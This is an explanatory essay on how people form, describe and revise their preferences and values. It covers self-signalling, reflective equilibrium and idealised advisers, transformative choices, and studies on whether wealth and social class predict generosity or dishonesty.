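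If people construct their preferences, satisfying those preferences may do less good than economists usually suppose. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* takes its title from Mark Twain's character, who gets other boys to pay him to let them paint a fence. It argues that if people don't reliably know whether they like something, nobody can assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

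Kahneman took a middle position in emails that Sugden later published. He accepted that people's choices depend on context, but thought that people often recognise one of their conflicting answers as more truly their own. One of his examples was a theatregoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after thinking about the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket and stuck to that answer. Kahneman concluded that people trusted the answer that took a broader view of their money.

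Kahneman admitted that this doesn't always work. People gave different answers about a public health programme depending on whether it was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. When they learned of the conflict, they were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was really theirs. He based both observations on informal studies. Sugden is more sceptical about true selves, partly because people's opinions about which answer is truly theirs may also depend on the context. Kahneman's distinction is still useful here, because Ruth may have a definite preference between reading and volunteering but none about exactly how much of her income to give away.

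### Describing a desire

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that describing a motive can partly make it what it is. Suppose Ruth loses a promotion to a colleague and thinks she is envious. After talking to a friend, she decides that she is angry because the selection was unfair. This changes what she wants. Envy would have made her pleased to see the colleague lose the job, but she now wants a fairer procedure, even for people she has never met.

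On Taylor's view, her feeling may not have been definitely one or the other until she put it into words. But she can still describe it wrongly. If she would have been just as upset after a fair selection, she is deceiving herself when she calls her feeling indignation.

Richard Moran emphasises deciding more than describing. If someone asks Ruth whether she wants to volunteer, she usually thinks about the shelter and whether the work is worth doing, rather than looking for evidence about her own mind. She forms the desire by making up her mind. Bradley similarly treats preference change as a judgement. A therapist might also convince Ruth, by pointing to her behaviour, that she wants her father's approval. She would then know about this desire much as she knows about other people's desires, and might see no reason to act on it.

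Many desires don't respond to either process. A smoker can decide that cigarettes aren't worth having and still crave one. A sceptic could say that Ruth's description merely caused her desire to change, as the label in the shop did when it reminded her of child labour. But even on this view, people can change what they want by trying to describe it, so asking someone about her values isn't always a neutral way to measure them.

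### Acting to think well of oneself

People also judge their own values by what they do, much as they judge their willpower in Bénabou and Tirole's model of personal rules. This gives them a reason to do things that make them look good to themselves. Economists call this self-signalling. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) sets out a general model of it, drawing on Bénabou and Tirole (2011). In this model, a person doesn't know exactly how strong one of her fixed traits is, such as how much she cares about others. She wants to believe that she is a good person, either because the belief is pleasant or because it gives her more to look forward to.

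Suppose Ruth is equally likely to be caring or indifferent. If she spends an afternoon at the shelter, she loses 3 in leisure. Helping gives her 2 if she is caring and 0 if she is indifferent. Being certain later that she is caring would be worth another 2.5, and being half certain would be worth half as much. If only a caring person would go, going proves that she is caring. A caring Ruth gains 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5 by going, while an indifferent Ruth would lose 0.5. So Ruth goes if she is caring and stays home if she is indifferent, as her later interpretation assumes.

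Better self-knowledge could make a caring Ruth stop volunteering. If she were permanently certain that she cared, going to the shelter would prove nothing new. She would lose 3 by going and gain only 2, so she would stay at home. According to Bénabou and Henkel, people who are least secure in an identity, such as recent converts to a religion, are often the most zealous in affirming it.

Payment can also change what an action shows about the person who takes it. If the shelter paid its volunteers 1 and going still proved that Ruth was caring, an indifferent Ruth would gain 0.5 by going. But if an indifferent Ruth always went, going would prove nothing. In equilibrium, an indifferent Ruth goes a quarter of the time, and going makes Ruth only 80 per cent certain that she is caring. An indifferent Ruth then gains nothing by going (1 + 0.8 × 2.5 − 3 = 0). A caring Ruth still volunteers, but she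 now has less reason to do so for the sake of her self-image.

Such models can explain why people avoid information about themselves. Someone who suspects that she wouldn't give up meat may prefer not to read about how farmers treat chickens, because if she knew, she could no longer eat chicken and still think of herself as kind to animals. The models can also explain moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people more willing to act selfishly afterwards. In these cases the person's trait stays the same, and only her beliefs about it and her reasons to protect those beliefs change.

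Bénabou and Henkel point out that concern for self-image can affect giving even when nobody is watching. But people could also give in private simply because they care about others. Offering people an excuse not to give helps distinguish the two explanations. If they care only about the recipient, an excuse that makes no difference to the recipient should not affect how much they give.

### Foreseeing one's own weakness

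The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that knowing one's own weaknesses can help or hurt, depending on whether the immediate part of a choice is unpleasant or pleasant. Suppose again that a person counts everything delayed at half its value. She has to fill in a tax form within three days, which will take 4 units of effort today, 6 tomorrow or 9 on the last day.

If she is unaware of her weakness, she plans to do the form tomorrow, because a cost of 6 tomorrow feels like only 3 today. But tomorrow she will compare that 6 with a later cost of 9, which will feel like 4.5, and she will put the form off again. If she foresees this, she knows that her choice today is between a cost of 4 now and a later cost that feels like 4.5, so she does the form at once.

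Suppose she has a cheese that improves with age, and eating it is worth 4 today, 6 tomorrow and 9 on the last day. If she is unaware of her weakness, she plans to wait for the 9, which feels like 4.5 today, but tomorrow she gives in and gets 6. If she foresees giving in, she knows that waiting will get her only the 6, which feels like 3 today, so she eats the cheese immediately for 4.

| | Tax form | Cheese |
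|---|---|---|
| Unaware of her weakness | Waits until the last day, cost 9 | Eats it tomorrow, worth 6 |
| Aware of her weakness | Does it today, cost 4 | Eats it today, worth 4 |

In the second case, she gives in early because she expects to give in later anyway. She would do better if she could have a friend keep the cheese until the last day, but she would see no reason to do that if she were unaware of her weakness. Self-knowledge therefore helps most when people can also restrict their own later choices.

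### Testing desires against facts and experience

Richard Brandt proposed that people can test whether they have good reason to keep a desire by seeing whether it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose Ruth still saves far more than she needs because she was once very poor. She knows that her job is secure, but this has no effect on her urge to save. If she pictured her secure income clearly each time she felt the urge, it might fade. If it did, Brandt would consider the desire irrational. The facts need not be new to her, because the test is about whether she has taken them in.

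The main objection to Brandt's test is that vividness can change desires for reasons unrelated to whether they are worth having. A medical student who watches films of operations every day may become so disgusted that she no longer wants to be a surgeon. That desire fails the test, but this hardly shows that it was flawed. A desire can also pass the test because it is too deep-rooted to respond to any facts. If Ruth's fear of poverty began in early childhood, reflecting on her bank balance might never reduce it.

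In 1986, Peter Railton described a more ordinary process using the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill because he is dehydrated. Lonnie craves milk, but clear drinks would do him more good. If he happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may start wanting clear drinks, even if he never understands why they helped. Experience can gradually bring people's wants closer to what is good for them. Railton also used an idealised adviser to define what is good for a person, but people can learn from experience in this way without one.

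How well this kind of feedback works depends on the person's experience. Lonnie feels better within hours, but a smoker enjoys every cigarette and may not fall ill for decades, so experience would strengthen his desire even though smoking is bad for him. Experience also can't correct people's mistakes about things they never try, as the shopping game showed. Someone with few options may learn to want the best of them, which can be hard to distinguish from an adaptive preference.

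### When introspection goes wrong

Thinking carefully about one's reasons can mislead a person about what they want. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1993 that people who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster later liked their choice less than people who chose without this analysis.

One explanation is that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. Suppose a painting is worth 8 to someone and a cartoon is worth 5. She likes the painting's colours without knowing why, so she can explain only 2 of its 8 points, but she can explain 4 of the cartoon's 5 points by its joke. When she has to give reasons, she picks the cartoon. A few weeks later, when she no longer thinks about her reasons, the cartoon is worth only 5 to her and she wishes she had taken the painting.

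On this explanation, she had a taste that introspection obscured, as the first account suggests. Someone who thinks preferences are constructed could reply that she formed one preference while analysing the posters and another while living with one. Either way, the result counts against a strong version of Taylor's view, since she said she preferred the cartoon but did not go on preferring it. This doesn't mean people should always avoid analysing their reasons. Someone choosing a mortgage can put most of what matters into words, and her first impression may be worth very little.

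Choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on whether people know the reasons for their opinions. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people moral or political questions, secretly altered some of their answers and then asked them to explain those answers. Many people defended positions they had not taken, sometimes the opposite of their own, and gave reasons that can't have caused their original answers.

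This doesn't mean people have no real opinions. Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it, and others may never have cared much about the question. According to Kanwal and Tran, research on choice in general suggests that choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. A lifelong campaigner against the death penalty would probably notice if her answer had been changed to support it.

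In follow-up studies, researchers ask participants the questions again later to see whether the false answers have a lasting effect. A shift towards the false answer in a private survey would be hard to explain as politeness. It also could not be the statistical illusion that Chen and Risen found in studies of ordinary choices, because the false answer came from the experimenters and is not evidence of what the participant already preferred.

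Even a lasting shift could have more than one cause. The participant may remember defending the opinion and conclude that she holds it, as models of self-signalling would suggest, or her own arguments may have convinced her. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking another group to argue for the same position as an exercise, knowing that it isn't theirs. If both groups shifted equally, the arguments would be the likely cause. If only the deceived group shifted, its members would have changed their values to fit a false belief about what those values already were.

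## Whether reflection leads to one stable set of values

A person who knows what she wants can still wish that she wanted something else. She may try to change her desires, and later doubt the standards she used to change them. Some philosophers expect this process to end in a reflective equilibrium. A few make the stronger claim that everyone who reflected for long enough would reach the same one.

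### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider distinguishes these from what Frankfurt called second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin to understand her patients better, without wanting to take any. She has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

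Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to stay clean, and Frankfurt called this kind of want a second-order volition. The other addict, whom he called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. She still takes the drug, just as he does, because her second-order volition hasn't weakened her craving.

In other cases a second-order desire removes a first-order one. Suppose Ruth is pleased whenever a rival at work fails, and wishes she weren't. She has lunch with him, stops comparing their results, and after some months his failures no longer please her. They used to add to her utility, so her utility function has changed.

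A second-order desire can also strengthen a first-order one. If Ruth wishes she cared more about strangers, she might spend her evenings with people who do. If the weight of help in her utility function then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, at a wealth of 100 she buys 29 units of help instead of 20.

If a desire changes after someone wants it to change, the second-order desire didn't necessarily cause the change. A smoker who wants to be rid of his craving might lose it because of an illness. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's notes on him, adds that people can feel unfree even when their will matches their second-order volitions, if they know the match is "only a happy chance".

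It is also unclear why the second-order desire should take priority. The philosopher Michael Smith argued, according to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), that anyone who bases reasons for action on desires has no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point on his blog, Hands and Cities, where he writes that wanting a colleague to suffer and wanting to be rid of that desire are both just desires. A second-order desire can also be worse than the desire it opposes. For example, a boy who loves poetry may wish he didn't because his father despises it. So a person who reflects has to examine her second-order desires as well, and then whatever standards she used to examine them.

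### Reflection as repeated revision

In ethics, people reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. These beliefs are inconsistent. He could decide that the cases do differ morally and go on buying suits, or he could decide that he must donate the money instead. Either change would make his beliefs consistent, so he can't use consistency to choose between them.

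Reflective equilibrium can be described as a fixed point. Let w be the weight Ruth gives to helping, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each round of reflection turns w into a new weight w′ by some rule. She is in equilibrium when w′ = w.

Ruth might follow the rule w′ = 0.5w + 0.3 if she went over the same arguments each time, found that they supported a weight of 0.6, and moved her current weight halfway there. Each round halves her distance from 0.6, so her weight approaches 0.6 from any starting point.

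Now take the rule w′ = 3w² − 2w³. Ruth might follow it if she thought back over three occasions when comfort and helping conflicted. Her present values affect how she sees them, so each independently has probability w of seeming to support helping. Her new weight is the probability that at least two of the three seem to, which is 3w²(1 − w) + w³, or 3w² − 2w³.

| Rounds of reflection | First rule, from 0.45 | First rule, from 0.55 | Second rule, from 0.45 | Second rule, from 0.55 |
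|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.588 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.597 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 8 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Under the second rule, two people who began almost in agreement end up at opposite extremes, and both are then in reflective equilibrium. A weight of exactly 0.5 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. When a weight is close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the gap between them by about the slope of the rule at that point. The second rule has a slope of 1.5 at 0.5, so gaps there grow, and a slope of 0 at 0 and 1, so gaps there vanish. The first rule has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so each round halves the gap.

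A person will settle from any starting point if her rule always shrinks gaps by at least some fixed proportion. Having an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that she will settle. Under w′ = 1 − w, the equilibrium is 0.5, but someone who starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. For two people to agree, their rules must also have the same end point. If Tom's rule is w′ = 0.5w + 0.1, he settles at 0.2, and further reflection brings him no closer to Ruth's 0.6. Stable values are also not necessarily good ones, since under the second rule complete indifference to strangers is as stable as complete devotion to them.

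Nobody has measured such a rule in a real person, and real values have more than one dimension. But researchers could test which rule is closer to the truth by recording people's views on a moral question, giving them time and good arguments on both sides, and repeating this several times. If people's views became more alike, their reflection would resemble the first rule, and if moderate differences became extreme, it would resemble the second.

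### Values after ideal reflection

Several philosophers have proposed that what a person would want after ideal reflection determines what is good for her. Her actual desires seem a poor standard because they can rest on mistakes. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew it was an unconscious robot. Sobel points out that people can also lack desires through inexperience. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, though he would love it if he tried it.

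The desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts may be no guide to what is good for her, because full information can change her so much. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Peter Railton avoids this problem by defining a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The mathematician would then take the labourer's situation into account. Similarly, in Railton's example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller, the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear drinks.

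The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases values on desires should idealise those desires. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no independent truth for better-informed desires to track.

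Sobel replies that these facts are about the options. Someone who wants to find her favourite ice cream rinses her mouth between flavours so that she can tell what each one is like, and she can do this without assuming that any flavour is objectively best. A desire based on false beliefs about an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. This answer works well for Alfred and for pineapple, but less well for Giovanni, who already knows all about suits and drowning children and has to decide which of his convictions to give up.

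In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would converge in what they wanted. In the terms of the last section, he expects everyone's rule to have the same end point. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

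### Which ideal self, and in what order it learns

A fully informed adviser would have to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like to live. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this. If the adviser lives all the lives and remembers them, its memories prevent it from experiencing most of them as the person would. In his example, someone who remembers many first kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who had never been kissed. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it ends up with separate verdicts from different points of view. For example, if Ruth could have become a nun or a soldier, the nun would rank Ruth's possible lives differently from the soldier, and it is unclear how to combine their rankings.

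Rosati (1995), who calls this figure an "Ideal Advisor", makes the related objection that appreciating some lives requires a particular character. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of "resolute obtuseness". An adviser who could fully appreciate both would need to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and therefore no basis for preferring either life.

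The easiest reply is to require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, questions Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since any way of judging lives would fail that standard. One commenter on the summary adds that if some versions of the adviser recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, responds more drastically by dropping idealised information and going back to actual desires. On a view like his, a man who drinks petrol in the belief that it is gin has made a mistake about how to get the gin he actually wants, and we can explain that mistake without an adviser.

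Order still matters even if we ask for less. Carlsmith points out that the order in which someone reads books or has experiences may affect the values she ends up with, even if she eventually reads the same books and has the same experiences. For example, suppose Ruth starts at 0.42 and uses the first revision rule once and the second the rest of the time. If she starts with the first rule, she rises to 0.51, and the second rule then takes her to 1. If she uses the second rule once before the first, she falls to 0.38, rises to 0.49, and then falls to 0 as she keeps using the second.

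It can also be hard to say which experiences count as learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self would read it. Beforehand, the book looks to her like brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it taught her something. One test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything, in which case she should distrust it. But people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think this discredits the attachment they have.

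Carlsmith objects to letting each person choose her own method of reflection, because her preferences about methods may conflict with each other or depend on what she had for breakfast. If her current preferences settle the matter anyway, she can no longer be wrong about how to reflect. Appealing to the method she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like letting the best voting system decide which voting system is best. This test is also too easy to pass. A man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing, since it convinced him that paperclips are important.

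These objections are a stronger case against reflection giving a unique answer than against it giving useful guidance. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and none would want to torture cats. If most of Ruth's possible advisers told her to worry less about money, she would have a good reason to consider it, even if they disagreed about everything else.

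### Why the ideal self should have authority

Even a single, well-defined adviser might want things that the actual person doesn't care about. In Norlin's summary of Rosati's argument, the adviser has to empathise with a person's friends to understand how much her bluntness hurts them. If the person herself has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it.

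Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for the actual person. If it wanted leisure for itself and hard labour for her, that would not be evidence that labour was good for her, since the adviser might simply be cruel. Requiring it to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone. The adviser might also have converted to a religion when the facts allowed this but did not require it. It would then want her to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from her point of view.

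Defenders answer that the adviser is less of a stranger than this suggests. On Railton's view, according to Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, facts about the actual person's dispositions determine what the adviser would want for her. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her motivations, so an informed self can take them into account. Sobel observes that travellers ask local people which restaurants are good without worrying that the resulting desires will be alien to them.

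Such replies are convincing when the adviser knows a little more than the person. They are less convincing when the adviser has complete information. Carlsmith imagines such an adviser as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny machines for a purpose it can't explain to him, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Its values developed from his, but so would the values of a brainwashed Carlsmith. He concludes that people can decide how far to trust such advisers, and that no ideal self has authority over a person who refuses to grant it. He thinks reflection requires choices that partly determine what a person's values are.

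### Whether reflection drives people apart

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people's present agreement is poor evidence that they would agree after reflection, because hardly anyone has reflected much yet. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, but if they each walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. The paper describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk of this kind.

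In the simplest random walk, where each step is equally likely to go either way along a line, the typical distance from the start is the square root of the number of steps. It is 10 steps after 100 and 100 steps after 10,000. If reflection changed values this way, a person with far more time to think, or much better help, would end up further from everyone else.

The best reply is that reflection should move people in similar directions, because it rids them of factual errors and contradictions, and they share the same facts and much the same human nature. Even a small tendency of this sort makes a large difference. If each step also takes a person 1 per cent of the way back towards some common point, her typical distance from that point never exceeds about 7 steps, however long she walks. With a pull of 50 per cent, as in Ruth's first rule, it never exceeds about 1.2 steps.

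MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much moral disagreement comes from factual disputes and from errors that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. But they doubt that removing these would be enough to produce agreement. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. If no moral truth exists, it is hard to see why they would reach the same answers. In terms of the random walk, reflection may pull each person towards a different point.

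If there is a moral truth, reflection could lead people to agree on it, but they might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two ways this could happen. If believing that something is right necessarily motivates people to do it, they may avoid learning truths that would require them to give up too much. If it doesn't, they may all learn the truth and not change what they do. Many people also don't want to act on whatever values they would reach through reflection. For example, a man may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after many years of studying ethics, he would give the money to strangers instead.

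How much agreement reflection produces probably depends on the question. Nearly everyone has similar reasons to dislike pain and being deceived, so reflection could well lead people to agree about cruelty and fraud. Shared facts and instincts give much less guidance on questions that people have little experience with, such as which new kinds of mind would be best to create.

Someone might still bet that all careful reflection leads to the same values. If it does, a person who refuses to reflect loses a great deal, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so she loses nothing by trying. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that this holds only for people whose values are still vague, because someone who is already sure of her values could lose them to a process with a more or less arbitrary result.

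### Working out old values or creating new ones

If Ruth's values were written down somewhere in her mind, reflection could only help her read them and act on them better. Carlsmith imagines a robot like this, whose program contains the instruction "maximize paperclips!". He thinks people's beliefs, values and habits of thought are too tangled for their values to be read this way, so reflection may have to settle questions whose answers aren't already in their minds.

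New terminal desires can arise without reflection. In Atheist Ethicist's (2016) retelling of Railton's story, Lonnie ends up wanting clear drinks even when he isn't dehydrated. The harder question is whether a person can acquire a new value deliberately and for good reasons.

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people do, in a process she calls aspiration. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so she may need to promise herself chocolate to stay awake during a symphony. But she already has some idea that the music is worth more than she can yet appreciate, and she acts on that idea while knowing it is incomplete.

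Stigler and Becker's music listener behaves much like Callard's student, although in their account his tastes never change. We could tell the two apart by offering the student a pill that gave her equal pleasure from the pop songs she already knows. If she wanted only pleasure, she should take it and skip the class. Callard's student would refuse, because the pill would not help her love the music she is trying to love.

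Other changes happen too abruptly for a person to adjust to them gradually. L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it teaches someone something she could not have learned in any other way and also changes what she values. Becoming a parent is a common example. Before Ruth has a child, she can't know what it will be like for her, and having the child may change her values. Expected utility theory requires a utility function, but it doesn't specify whether she should use the one she has now or the one she will have later. Paul suggests that people in this position can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

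Richard Pettigrew tries to keep such choices within decision theory. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he proposes that a person treat herself as a group of her past, present and future selves, and judge each outcome by a weighted average of how much those selves value it. Suppose Ruth now values life without a child at 6 and life with one at 4. If she adopts a child, she will come to value life with one at 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay the same. With equal weights on her present and future selves, adopting is worth 6.5 and remaining childless is worth 6, so she should adopt, as she should whenever her future self has more than 40 per cent of the weight.

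Pettigrew also gives weight to past selves if they made sacrifices for the present one. Perhaps a younger Ruth saved for years so she could travel, and gave a value of 9 to life without a child and 1 to life with one. If the past self gets a fifth of the weight and the other two get two fifths each, adopting is worth 5.4 and staying childless is worth 6.6. This reverses the answer, although nothing about Ruth's present or future has changed. Pettigrew accepts that his theory doesn't fix the weights exactly. It also needs a common scale for the values of different selves, which may be hard to find.

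Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, proposes a simpler standard, on which how good a life is depends only on how the person feels about it while living it. If Ruth's numbers are comparable, the life with a child is better, at 9 against 6, whatever she thinks of parenthood while childless.

Both approaches have trouble with values that are too easy to create. Suppose Ruth now gives a life of staring at a wall a value of 0, but a drug would make her value it at 20. Bykvist's standard ranks that life above both of the others, and Pettigrew's average gives it 10 if her current and drugged selves get equal weight, so both approaches imply that she should take the drug. Pettigrew could avoid this by giving the drugged self very little weight, but he would need a reason for doing so that didn't apply equally to the parent.

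Callard's account offers a possible reason. The music student works towards her new value and understands it a little better at each stage, whereas the drug would give Ruth a value she had no sense of beforehand. But a cult recruit can also work hard to believe, and feel that he understands more every week.

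## Whether people and societies become more moral as they grow richer

Someone who feels that her values have improved may be mistaken, as the cult recruit could be. Researchers who ask whether wealth makes people more moral therefore look at what people do or how they answer surveys, but they don't all use the same standard. Studies that compare rich and poor individuals mostly count giving, volunteering and helping as moral, and lying and cheating as immoral. Surveys of whole countries ask about tolerance, trust and respect for authority. Historians may ask which outsiders a society protects, such as foreigners, enslaved people or animals. The answer can depend on the standard, since a banker who gives generously and never lies might still despise immigrants.

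### Social class, giving and cheating

The psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues argued in *Having less, giving more* (2010) that poorer people are more generous because caring about others helps them cope with a more hostile environment. In four studies, each with roughly 80 to 155 participants, people of lower social class gave more points to a stranger, thought people should give a larger share of their salary to charity, trusted a stranger with more points, and were more willing to help a lab partner who had arrived late.

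Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, then reported seven studies of dishonest or inconsiderate behaviour.

| What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether 274 cars waited their turn at a junction | Higher-status cars cut in more often (12% of all cars did) |
| Whether 152 cars stopped for a pedestrian | Higher-status cars failed to stop more often (35% of all cars did) |
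| Answers about eight tempting situations | People of higher class were more likely to say they would act unethically |
| Sweets taken from a jar meant for children | 1.17 if people had just compared themselves with those at the bottom of society, 0.60 if with those at the top |
| Stated chance of telling a job candidate that the job would soon end | About 4.6 percentage points lower for each step up in self-rated class |
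| Reported total of five dice rolls that really came to 12 | About 0.2 higher for each step up |
| Willingness to steal or take bribes at work | Higher among people of higher class, unless participants had first listed benefits of greed |

Piff and colleagues attributed part of the difference to upper-class people viewing greed more favourably. In the last study, lower-class participants who had just listed three benefits of greed were as willing to behave unethically as upper-class ones. The researchers concluded that the classes may have the same capacity for unethical behaviour and differ only in their default tendency towards it.

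The evidence was weaker than seven positive results suggest. At the pedestrian crossing, for example, the observers saw only five cars of the lowest status and 13 of the highest. A critic, Francis, calculated that even if the effects were real, the chance that all seven studies would succeed was 2 per cent, which is equivalent to each study having about a 57 per cent chance (cited in Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015, *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*). Francis suspected publication bias, in which unsuccessful results go unreported.

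Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the findings. Minah Jung, Paul Smeets and colleagues returned to Berkeley, where Piff's team had watched the cars, and made about two and a half times as many observations. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), they crossed the road 394 times and watched 683 cars at a second location. Drivers of expensive cars were no more likely than drivers of cheap ones to ignore pedestrians or cut off other drivers. The team also notes in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* that research in economics and sociology has found that people of higher status behave better. Stamos (2020), in *Having less, giving more?*, reports two replications of the 2010 studies, with plans registered in advance. One closely copied the original game among Californian students and found no significant relationship between class and giving.

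*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) contains the largest set of replications, with 33,536 people surveyed in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. In the task with the job candidate, people of higher class were slightly less likely to lie in three of the countries, and the difference in Switzerland was not significant. The effects were tiny in the United States and France, where a rise of one standard deviation in class went with a fall of 0.03 standard deviations in dishonesty. In India the fall was 0.12 standard deviations.

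People of higher class looked worse by some standards. In three of the four countries they were more narcissistic, and in three they felt more entitled. In all four, participants thought better of highly educated people than of less educated ones, and this bias was stronger among people of higher class. Batruch and colleagues conclude that higher-class people seem more oriented towards both themselves and others. Someone who cares most about honesty and someone who cares most about respect for people of low status could therefore draw different moral conclusions from the same data.

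Studies of charity can make the poor look more generous than the rich if they leave out households that give nothing, which are more common among the poor. An American newspaper analysis that left them out found that donors in the lowest income groups gave 4.3 per cent of their income and donors in the highest group 2.1 per cent. If, for example, 30 per cent of poor households and 80 per cent of rich ones donated, the average poor household would give 1.3 per cent of its income and the average rich one 1.7 per cent. Korndörfer and colleagues analysed eight large and representative data sets, including one on 9,363 German households, and found that people of higher class were more likely to donate, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and helped more. In a game with 1,421 players, they also trusted strangers more and were more trustworthy.

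*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis by Junhui Wu, Shenghua Luan and colleagues, combines 1,106 results from 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. The correlation between class and helping others was 0.065. If both were normally distributed, about 52 per cent of the upper half by class would be more helpful than the median person, compared with 48 per cent of the lower half. This difference is too small to predict an individual's generosity from their class, but it counts against the claim that rich people are generally more selfish.

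The correlation between social class and prosociality was 0.079 for actual behaviour but only 0.039 for intentions. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, explains this by ability: people of different classes want to help about equally, but those with more resources can do so more easily. In the same way, Ruth can give more as she gets richer while her utility function stays fixed. The correlation was also higher when others could see the behaviour (0.065) than in private (0.016), which suggests that reputation matters too. But only a few studies measured this, and Batruch and colleagues found no such difference when they directly compared public and private giving. In the Dutch envelope experiment, rich households returned far more post even though nobody was watching.

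### Money that arrives by chance

Like the envelope experiment, these studies compare different people, so they can't show that money changed anyone. Lotteries provide a better test, because winners resemble other players who bought similar tickets, and researchers can compare winners' attitudes before and after they win. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee studied British winners this way and reported that winning moved them to the political right and made them less egalitarian. Whether that made them less moral depends on whether one thinks redistribution is just.

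A large American experiment found much less effect on politics. A non-profit organisation gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the money did not affect political participation and left political preferences largely unchanged. In the general population, people with higher incomes are more economically conservative, but the experiment ruled out an effect of that size. Richer people's views on economic policy may therefore come mostly from something other than their income, although three years of payments may not affect people as a lifetime of wealth would.

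OpenResearch, which ran the study, reports that the payments raised recipients' financial support for other people by $22 a month, or 26 per cent. No other category of spending rose by a larger percentage, so this support took up a larger share of their spending, as luxury goods do when income rises. But $22 is only about 2 per cent of the extra $950 a month they received, and support for relatives is weak evidence of concern for strangers.

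In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Dwyer and colleagues followed 200 people from seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, participants spent more than $6,400 on things that helped other people, including almost $1,700 given to charities. Half the participants had to describe their spending on Twitter and the others kept it private, but this made no significant difference to their generosity.

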